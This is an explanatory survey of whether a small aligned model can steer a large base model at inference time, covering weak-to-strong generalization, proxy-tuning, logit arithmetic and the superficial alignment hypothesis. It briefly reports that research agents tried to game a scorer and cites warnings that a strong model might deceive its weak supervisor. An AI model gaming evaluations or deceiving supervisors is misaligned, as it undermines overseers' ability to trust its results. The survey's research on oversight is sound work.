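# Can a small aligned language model guide a larger base model at inference time?

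## What would it mean for a weak model to supply alignment?

Weak-to-strong guidance at inference time is a family of methods for making a large language model behave like an assistant without changing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and inference is the stage at which people use the trained network. A small model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests (the guide) runs alongside a large model that does neither reliably, and influences what the large model writes. Many of the founding results date from 2023 and 2024 and use Llama-2-generation models, and work on the idea has continued into 2026.

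### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is then exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. If there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Anyone with access to the logits can therefore change the output without changing the model's weights. For example, adding 2 to the third logit above makes the third token as likely as the first.

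Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which developers adjust a network's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. *Tülu 3 opens language model post-training up to more tasks* (2024), a post from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that pretraining takes millions of dollars of compute and trillions of tokens, and describes the resulting model as not ready for use and lacking safety.

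Developers usually fix this with further training. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then they train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An aligned model is one that has had this kind of training. Researchers usually compare guidance with the directly tuned model, which is the large model after it has had such training itself.

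### What "aligned" and "weak" mean

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) has a small aligned model write a few of the large model's tokens. In a footnote, it defines alignment chiefly as the ability to follow instructions, not conformity to human values or norms. Its experiments fit that definition, since they score answers to benchmark questions and check responses to unsafe prompts. The broader sense of alignment concerns dependable aims and values, meaning whether a system would go on acting as people intend in situations that nobody tested or could check. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Its users need to know whether the code is safe to run, but they cannot find out by reading it. A guide that gets a base model to answer politely and refuse a request for a weapon recipe has supplied alignment in the narrow sense.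 It is much harder to tell whether the guide has supplied any of the broader kind, and refusal benchmarks cannot show this.

"Weak" is ambiguous too, since it can mean fewer parameters or lower ability. Size is also relative. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) points out that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters is large beside the older BERT, which has 110 million, and small beside GPT-4. The scale has also shifted over time. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the "weak teacher" paired with a stronger model has 276 billion parameters, several times as many as the large models in most of the early experiments.

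Ability does not follow size closely, because newer models are better and alignment training changes what a model will do on request. Fei and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using a plain instruction and no worked examples. Gemma-2-2b-it, an aligned model with about 2 billion parameters, solved 63.8%. Llama-2-70b-chat, an older aligned model roughly thirty times its size, solved 48.5%. The untuned Gemma-2-27b solved only 6.7%, although its directly tuned version reached 85.4%. The untuned model presumably has much of the skill needed to close that gap but does not show it when given only an instruction. So in a typical experiment, the small guide has fewer parameters and less potential than the base model, but may still be much better at the task as posed.

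### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The phrase "weak-to-strong" comes from a different kind of experiment. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes the worry behind it, which is that people will one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, while today's methods rely on people being able to tell good behavior from bad. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise such systems, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human.

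They first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task. It then labeled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a large base model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels to set a performance ceiling. Their measure was performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI writes as (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak). A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the ceiling.

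The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. In almost every setting the student beat its supervisor, but by very different margins:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language-classification datasets | typically about half when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4 |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size |
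| Predicting human preferences for ChatGPT answers | roughly 10%, almost never above 20% |

Adding a training term that reinforces the large model's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak label, raised the median on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did not fix the poor result on the preference task, as OpenAI acknowledged. That failure matters most here because RLHF depends on predicting human preferences.

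Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model can outperform the small model whose labels it learns from because it already has the relevant ability from pretraining, so the labels need only indicate which task to perform. None of their methods worked in every setting, and they list reasons to discount their results. Future models may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas their large models were not specifically trained to imitate small models. The pretraining text also probably contained human-level answers to many similar questions, which makes the ability easier to bring out than a superhuman one would be.

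Later work has examined when weak supervision succeeds. With unlimited weak labels, a student would in principle learn to copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this on the preference task, where accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the mechanism for linear regression. With only *m* weak labels, the student can move in only *m* dimensions of its parameter space, so it cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly. Adding labels removes this constraint and eventually the benefit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long. In its error bounds, the student's success depends on a supervisor that generalizes well and whose confidence tracks its accuracy.

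The effect can reverse, with the student doing worse than its supervisor, when conditions differ from those in the supervisor's training. This happened in 11 of 19 cases of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which tested image models. For language models, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains when the two models are closer in size.

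Selecting the weak model's labels more carefully helps a good deal. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 43.1% on general-knowledge questions to supervise a 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 65.1%. Training on the weak model's labels raised the larger model's score to 69.3%, so a supervisor can improve a model that is better than itself. Training only on the labels that a small classifier rated as reliable raised it to 73.7%, compared with 73.8% for correct labels. The classifier itself has to be trained on correct labels, but these can come from a different benchmark.

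Another recent result needs more caution. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, reached 0.97 in five days. On tasks the agents had not used to develop it, their best method scored 0.94 for math and 0.47 for coding. But the agents could submit to the scorer as often as they liked, which favors methods fitted to one test, and some agents tried to game the scorer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and found a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

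Nearly all of this work measures accuracy. Researchers have raised more concerns about alignment in the broader sense than they have tested. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned supervisor could pass on its misalignment, but does not test this. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) warns that a strong model might deceive its supervisor in areas the supervisor does not know.

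### Guidance without training

Unlike weak-to-strong generalization, inference-time guidance doesn't train the large model on anything the small one produced. Liang and colleagues make this distinction when they separate work that trains a strong student on weak supervision from work that guides a frozen one. Their own method guides a frozen model, though it transfers reasoning skill and not alignment. The two models take turns extending a shared chain of reasoning, and the larger one gives the answer. On 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, this raised the large model's best accuracy from 78.1% to 81.6%.

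Because the large model isn't trained, it doesn't gradually overfit to the guide's errors, but it also retains nothing from the guidance. The guide therefore has to run whenever the large model does. Without the guide, the base model is exactly what it was, so anyone with a copy of its weights can run it unguided. Liang and colleagues also note that an operator must serve both models and that the extra calls may add expense and delay.

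Researchers accept these drawbacks for two reasons, and one is to save money. Developers ordinarily repeat alignment training for every model size in every family. Fei and colleagues cite Tulu 3 405B, a large open model from the Allen Institute (Ai2), whose reinforcement-learning stage took 11,776 H100 chip-hours. (They call it the RLHF stage, but Ai2 says it rewarded answers that a program could verify, such as solutions to math problems.) Ai2 used 256 chips, so the stage lasted about 46 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $35,000, far less than the millions that pretraining costs. The saving therefore matters most to groups that can't get 256 H100s, or that want to try many alignment recipes on many large models. It also shrinks with use, because training is a one-time expense, while the guide adds to the cost of every answer.

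The other reason is trust. If people can test a small model thoroughly, perhaps they can rely on it to control a large model they understand less well. Chen and Varoquaux give this some support, since they note that small models are cheaper to run and that smaller, shallower ones tend to be easier to interpret. But most of the models in their survey have fewer than a billion parameters, while the guides in these experiments often have several billion, and nobody can read a 7-billion-parameter network like a short program. Testing the guide alone also doesn't show how the pair will behave, because the large model still supplies much of the text, along with any harmful knowledge or bad habits the guide fails to catch.

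### Measuring how much a guide supplies

To compare results across papers it helps to have a single measure. Gap closed is the share of the improvement from direct tuning that guidance achieves:

gap closed = (guided score − base score) / (directly tuned score − base score)

Suppose a base model scores 20 on a test, the same model with a guide scores 50, and the directly tuned model scores 60. The guide has closed (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 75%, of the gap.

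Gap closed starts from the large model's own untrained score, while PGR starts from the small model's. The "recovery" figure of Uzunoğlu and colleagues has the same form as gap closed, and it is 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered weak labels. Measuring from the weak supervisor's score, as Burns and colleagues would, raises it to 85%.

Gap closed also doesn't account for how well the guide does alone. On the GSM8K scores above, Gemma-2-2b-it alone would close 73% of the gap between the base and the directly tuned Gemma-2-27b. The large model contributes to the score only if the guided pair closes more than 73%.

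## Why might a small aligned model be enough?

A small model seems to have little to offer a large one, which has absorbed more facts and reasons better. The argument that it can still act as a guide has three premises:

1. Pretraining gives the large base model nearly all the knowledge and ability it needs.
2. Alignment training changes only a few of the tokens a model writes.
3. Small and large aligned models choose similar tokens at those few places.

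If all three claims hold, the large model can write most of an answer, and the guide only has to supply the tokens that turn it into an assistant's answer. Most of the evidence for these claims dates from 2023 and 2024, when developers used post-training (any training after pretraining) mainly to teach models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

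Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the first premise the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a fairly small set of examples should turn a base model into an assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests whether a small amount of data is enough for alignment by training LLaMa 65B on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained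 with RLHF, in 65%. These assistants had different base models from LIMA, so the results reflect differences in pretraining as well as alignment. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is cleaner because it has the same base model as LIMA. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA, even though Alpaca was trained on 52 times as many examples.

The results on refusals are weaker. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed the model declining a request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 potentially sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. The test is small, but it suggests that teaching a model a helpful manner takes fewer examples than teaching it to refuse reliably.

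*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a method for aligning base models without any training. It places general instructions and as few as three fixed example answers before the user's question. In the paper's evaluation, base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b prompted this way matched or beat their tuned versions. The base models presumably already had most of what they needed to answer well, since so few examples were enough.

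Neither experiment shows that a small model can guide a large one. Zhou and colleagues trained the large model directly, and in URIAL people wrote the examples. Even if a large model needs little help, we have to know what alignment training changes in a model's text to tell whether a small model can give that help.

### Which tokens alignment training changes

Lin and colleagues studied this one token at a time. They had an aligned model answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave its base version the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

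In 1,000 examples comparing Llama-2-7b with its chat version, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were unshifted, meaning the base model also ranked them first, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5–7% the paper gives for its three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Shifted tokens were mostly greetings, connecting words, list openers and words of caution or refusal, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Factual content was mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model also ranked first most of the words giving the breed's name, weight and length. The shift was largest at the start of an answer and then decreased. Lin and colleagues interpret these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

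In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in text written under guidance. Their method, proxy-tuning, adds to the large model's logits the difference between the guide's logits and those of the same small model before tuning. For each token the guided Llama-2-13B chose, they measured how much guidance had raised its probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probability rose most for words such as "Here", "Additionally" and "While". Typical phrases were "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

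Liu and colleagues also compared the effect of guidance on the two sides of equations in math problems. To write "16 − 3 = 13", a model must first decide what to subtract from what, which then determines the result. Guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign and 0.056 to the right. They concluded that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, not knowledge.

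This supports the idea that facts come from pretraining, but it fits less well with the idea that alignment is only a matter of format, because deciding what to subtract is part of solving the problem. The averages can't rule out that the guide just prompts the large model to work step by step, and that the large model then finds the right steps itself. They also can't rule out that the right-hand side had less room to rise, since a base model given "16 − 3 =" may already be confident of the answer.

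### Whether small and large aligned models agree

Fei and colleagues used a similar test on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, an open model from Ai2. They took 200 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and a collection of open-ended requests. They counted a position as alignment-related if the aligned model's top token ranked below third among the base model's predictions.

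In practice nobody would have the large aligned model to compare against, so Nudging, a guidance method, uses the base model's confidence to decide when the small model should write. Confidence is the probability the base model gives to its own top token, and the small model writes when it falls below a threshold. On GSM8K, when Llama-2-70b's confidence was below 0.1, it disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of alignment-related positions while flagging only 11% of all tokens.

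They then tested the third premise by checking how often the large aligned model's top token was among the small aligned model's top three at alignment-related positions:

| Aligned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

The small and large aligned models usually agree in the Llama-2 and Gemma-2 families, especially on math, but usually disagree in the OLMo family. The size gap doesn't explain this, because the OLMo models are closer in size than either of the other pairs. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo may be too weak, or its alignment training may have differed from the larger model's. We therefore can't expect every pair of aligned models in a family to make similar choices.

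Guidance was still useful despite the low agreement. OLMo-7b with the small guide scored slightly higher on average than the directly tuned OLMo-7b, although the tuned model's scores were low. A guide can apparently help by choosing a different token than the large aligned model would, as long as that token leads to an equally good response.

### What the token counts leave open

In both studies, the base model reads text that an aligned model has already written. If that text begins "Great question! Here are some common types:", almost any competent language model will continue with a list. Without that opening, the base model might have written more questions. So the high agreement late in an answer may partly reflect the aligned text before it. This is encouraging if, as Lin and colleagues believe, a good opening is enough to keep a base model answering well. But a guided answer mixes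 tokens from two models, and a poor token from either one changes everything that follows. The counts don't measure how such errors build up.

The top-three rule is also lenient, because it counts a token as a match even when it was only a model's second or third choice. In Lin and colleagues' study, the base model would have written a different token from the aligned model at 22.3% of positions under greedy decoding, but only 7.8% are mismatches under the rule. In Fei and colleagues' table, agreement on the top choice can't be higher than the agreement shown and is probably lower. However, many mismatches are harmless, since it hardly matters whether an answer opens with "Sure" or "Certainly".

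Averages also give every token equal weight. Consider a 200-token answer in which 7% of positions, or 14 tokens, are alignment-related. If the small model had an independent 83% chance of matching the large one at each of these, it would match at all 14 in only about 7% of answers. A mismatch usually wouldn't matter, but it could occur at the token that decides between "Sure" and "I cannot", or between adding and subtracting.

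Swapping tokens between models gives more direct evidence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, studied reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, as in Tulu 3. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, it compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. The base and trained models gave almost the same next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one.

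The team then let the base model write most of an answer and inserted tokens from the trained model at selected points. A small fraction of such tokens was enough to recover the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's answers brought its performance down to the base level. Here the base model continued from its own text, so the result doesn't depend on reading a finished answer. It strongly supports the claim that a few tokens can account for most of an improvement. It also shows that a change isn't superficial just because it affects few tokens, since these tokens made a large difference to performance in mathematics.

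The study is less reassuring about a small guide. The inserted tokens came from a trained model the same size as the base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller model would have chosen them. The less conservative recipe also changed some predictions about which the base model was already confident, and a rule that intervenes only when confidence is low would miss those. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, so the number of tokens that change depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* measured differences between whole probability distributions, not ranks, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues'.

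### Evidence that post-training improves reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the superficial alignment hypothesis most directly, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on growing sets of examples for math, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores kept rising with more examples, when they should have leveled off early if a few were enough. They followed a power law, *P* ∝ *D*<sup>1/*b*</sup>, where *P* is the score, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each case. If *b* were 4, for example, 16 times as many examples would double the score.

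Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes to see what was improving. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, much as Zhou and colleagues would predict, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore accept the hypothesis for style but call it "at best, an over-simplification" of post-training as a whole.

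They also questioned how LIMA's success was measured. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8b on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K math examples. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K test problems, and the math-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using Zhou and colleagues' judging prompt, it rated the LIMA-trained copy better 84.4% of the time and the math-trained copy better 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o was rewarding a chatbot's style and overlooking wrong answers. This didn't happen on multi-step factual questions, where it favored the more accurate model. Still, the math result is a good reason not to treat preference ratings, which were LIMA's main evidence, as evidence about reasoning.

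Raghavendra and colleagues also wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama-3-8b's pretraining data ended. Before seeing the news, the base model answered 12% of the two-step questions correctly, and a copy already trained on multi-step reasoning answered 27%. With the relevant event in the prompt, the scores rose to 34% and 71%, so the trained copy's lead grew from 15 points to 37. This suggests that post-training can improve how well a model uses facts that were never in its pretraining data.

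*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that success with a few examples or a prompt shows only that superficial methods work to some degree. It tries to measure that degree by retraining only the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into logits. Whatever a base model can do after this change counts as superficial. Retraining the output layer wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K.

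The increase from 14.7% to 46.5% with the same number of examples could mean that the model learned to reason, or that it could already do the arithmetic and learned to set out the steps. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for the second explanation, writing that models may learn to apply their reasoning more effectively.

### The defenders' reply

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, agree that the original hypothesis was too vague. Words like "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no fixed meaning, so supporters and critics were often testing different claims. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a base model to reach a given score:

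*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on task *T* when it can use a model with weights *θ*

The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. Measuring its length in bits lets us compare LIMA's 1,000 examples with URIAL's prompt. The hypothesis is now that, given a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program where they would otherwise need a very long one.

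On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. None of the three base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored above 29.6% unaided. The shortest useful programs mostly worked by supplying a compressed prompt. These results partly answer Raghavendra and colleagues, because scores can keep rising with more data even if a tiny amount of information produces most of the gain. OLMo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested retraining only the output layer, which gave neither short programs nor high scores. Its failure on reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how much information reasoning tasks need.

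This is a good reply, but the new hypothesis is weaker than the old one because it claims only that a short program can reach strong performance, not the best performance. For the smaller SmolLM3, the GSM8K score stopped improving only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Even then, the base model's best score was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% for the fully post-trained version. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that some of that gap may come from GSM8K training data in the post-training mix. They also admit that they have no principled cutoff for "short" and that their figures are upper limits, since somebody might find a shorter program.

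The result shows that very little information can greatly change what a 32-billion-parameter model does. But the researchers used training data for the task to choose that information, while a guide has to produce useful tokens for whatever the user asks.

### Bringing out skills or adding them

The same dispute has continued over reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve models' reasoning as well as their behavior. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a trained model does much better than its base model on the first attempt, but that the base model often catches up if it can try many times. This suggests that training makes the base model's rare successes common. Yuan and colleagues (2025), however, taught a model two functions, *f* and *g*, without showing it the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then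 taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

Qu argues that both can be right because the answer depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution more likely. If it can do each step but never combines them, it has to learn to. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some that could reliably do every step still failed to improve, because they never reached a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest amount of training on combining steps fixed this and allowed large gains.

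Other recent work also attributes much of a model's ability to pretraining, but not all of it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had seen only error-free math solutions in pretraining. It learned to correct mistakes only when fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a few supervised examples taught OLMo-2-1B the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. That experiment used only one small model, but its result fits the split between style and reasoning that Raghavendra and colleagues found. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that a higher score after training doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or began to use an old one more reliably, a caveat that applies to most of this literature.

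Qu's distinction suggests where a small guide is most likely to work. If the large base model already produces good answers some of the time, the guide only needs to make them more likely. If the large model can do the steps but not combine them, the guide must know how to combine them and must intervene at the right moments. If the large model can't do the steps at all, the pair can rely only on the guide's own skill. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that post-training now often aims to improve math and coding too, citing Llama-3 as an example, and leave open how well their method would work with such improvements.

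## Can the difference between two small models steer a large one?

Logit arithmetic is the most direct way for a small model to guide a large one. At every token, the software runs three models on the same text: the large base model, the guide, and the guide's untuned twin, which is the small model as it was before alignment training. It then combines their logits:

new logits = large base model's logits + (guide's logits − untuned twin's logits)

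The difference in parentheses captures how alignment training changed the small model. If training made "Sure" a more likely start to an answer, the difference makes "Sure" more likely in the large model too. Anything the guide and its twin share, including gaps in their knowledge, cancels out.

### A worked example

Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. So the rule is equivalent to multiplying the large model's probability for each token by the guide's, dividing by the twin's, and rescaling the results. Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg, and only three next tokens are possible. "Place" would begin an instruction, "Eggs" a general remark, and "How" another question.

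| | "Place" | "Eggs" | "How" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Untuned twin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Guide | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Guide ÷ twin | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Large base model × (guide ÷ twin) | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The large model would most likely have written another question. With guidance, it will probably give an instruction.

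The large model's knowledge can survive this process even when the small guide lacks it. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small guide favors a place over a year as the answer, but it doesn't favor the right city over a wrong one. The large base model favors the right city over the wrong one, but it doesn't favor a place over a year.

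In an invented example, the large base model gives 30% to Paris (the right answer), 5% to the wrong city and 65% to the year. The twin gives 20%, 20% and 60%, and the guide gives 44%, 44% and 12%. The guide's probability divided by the twin's is 2.2 for both cities and 0.2 for the year. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling them to total 100% raises Paris to 73%, even though the guide gave both cities the same probability.

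### Where the formula came from

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced the formula as a way to stop models from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one small model, the expert, on online comments that nobody had marked as toxic, and another, the anti-expert, on toxic comments. They then added the difference between the two to a base model's logits:

new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

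The number α sets the strength of the steering, and the experiments used a value of 2. Before adding the difference, the method discards the base model's least likely tokens so that the steering can't promote nonsense.

DExperts tested steering on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless openings, sampling 25 continuations of each. Without steering, an automated classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the openings. Steering with an expert and anti-expert of the same size as the base model reduced this to 12.8%, and a pair built on the smallest GPT-2 reduced it to 11.8%. The non-toxic expert alone still produced toxic text for 46.4% of openings, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the expert and anti-expert.

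Human raters, who compared individual continuations, saw a smaller effect than the classifier's figures showed. They judged the steered text less toxic 10% more often than they judged GPT-2's text less toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. A smaller effect is partly to be expected, because the classifier's figures count an opening as toxic if any one of its 25 continuations is toxic.

Two later methods, emulated fine-tuning (Mitchell and colleagues) and proxy-tuning (Liu and colleagues), kept the formula but changed the pair of small models. Both use an ordinary aligned model as the expert and the same model before alignment training as the anti-expert. The difference between the two models therefore represents everything that training changed, rather than one attribute such as toxicity. Both methods set α to 1 in their main experiments.

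### Deriving the rule

Mitchell and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the formula, which starts from the usual goal of RLHF. Besides a high reward, developers want the tuned model to stay close to a reference model, normally the base model it started from, so that it doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining. Training therefore looks for the model *π* that maximizes

average reward − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>)

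KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much *π* differs from the reference model *π*<sub>ref</sub>. It's the average of log(*π*(*y*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) over the texts *y* that *π* writes, and it's zero only if the two models are identical. The constant *β* sets the size of the penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution step by step. First, define a model that takes the reference model's probability for each text and scales it according to the reward *r*(*y*):

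*π*\*(*y*) = *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*\*(*y*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*

If we put this expression into the training goal, the reference model cancels out and we're left with

*β* log *Z* − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*)

*Z* doesn't depend on *π*, and the divergence can't be less than zero, so the best possible model is *π*\*. Ideal tuning therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by exp(reward/*β*), then rescales.

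The second equation also works in reverse. Given a guide and its untuned twin, it says that *β* times the log ratio is the reward for which the guide is the ideal model, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The pair can then act as a reward model, even if nobody trained one. To find the ideal model for this reward when the large base model is the reference, we substitute it into the first equation:

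*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*<sub>large</sub>(*y*) × *π*<sub>guide</sub>(*y*) / *π*<sub>twin</sub>(*y*)

The *β* has canceled out, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into the addition and subtraction of logits.

This works whether or not the guide's developers used RLHF, because there is always some reward for which a given tuned model is ideal. Since such a reward always exists, the derivation doesn't show that it is a good one, or that the large model would have learned the same reward from the same training. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that proxy-tuning uses the change in a small model to approximate the change that direct tuning would make in the large one. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same formula to stop models from drawing on later events when they make predictions about the past.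 It notes that the formula can recover the target model exactly only if the difference between the target and the large model is linear in the logits. Experiments are needed to determine whether the approximation is good enough.

### Why choosing one token at a time is approximate

The derivation has another gap. It gives probabilities for whole texts, but a language model writes one token at a time, and no computer can list every possible text to find *Z*. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each next token and rescale at every step, which isn't the same as rescaling once for the whole text.

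To match the whole-text formula exactly, the probability of each next token would need an extra factor:

large model's probability × (guide ÷ twin) × *F*

*F* is the average of guide ÷ twin for the rest of the text, over all the large model's possible continuations after that token. If the twin generated the rest, *F* would always be 1, because weighting each continuation by the twin's probability would cancel the denominator and leave the guide's probabilities, which add up to 1. So adding the small pair's difference to the twin's own logits gives back the guide exactly. The large model continues texts differently from the twin, so *F* can be high after one token and low after another, but logit arithmetic leaves it out.

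A simpler case shows what can go wrong without lookahead. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) considers a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a rule that exactly one of them must be 1. The valid sequences are 001, 010 and 100, and each should come up a third of the time. But software that enforces the rule one digit at a time gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first digit, because both are allowed. This doesn't account for the fact that two valid sequences start with 0 and only one starts with 1, so 100 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter each.

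Logit arithmetic does have some lookahead, because the guide's training took account of how whole answers turned out. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a tuned model's logits can stand for future reward as well as for the next word. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) gives the corresponding equation for a single token:

*β* × log ratio = *Q* − *V*

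*V* is the value of the text so far, and *Q* is its value with the token added. Their difference, the advantage, is how much better the token is than an average choice. However, both values assume that the small tuned model will write the rest. Zhanhui Zhou and others similarly note in *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) that the log ratio of a partial answer tracks its value under the small tuned model, and that the large model may not be able to achieve that value.

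Suppose a math problem has a short solution using algebra and a long one using arithmetic. If the small model usually makes mistakes in algebra, training will steer it toward arithmetic. The log ratio will then push the large model toward arithmetic too, even if the large model would have done the algebra correctly.

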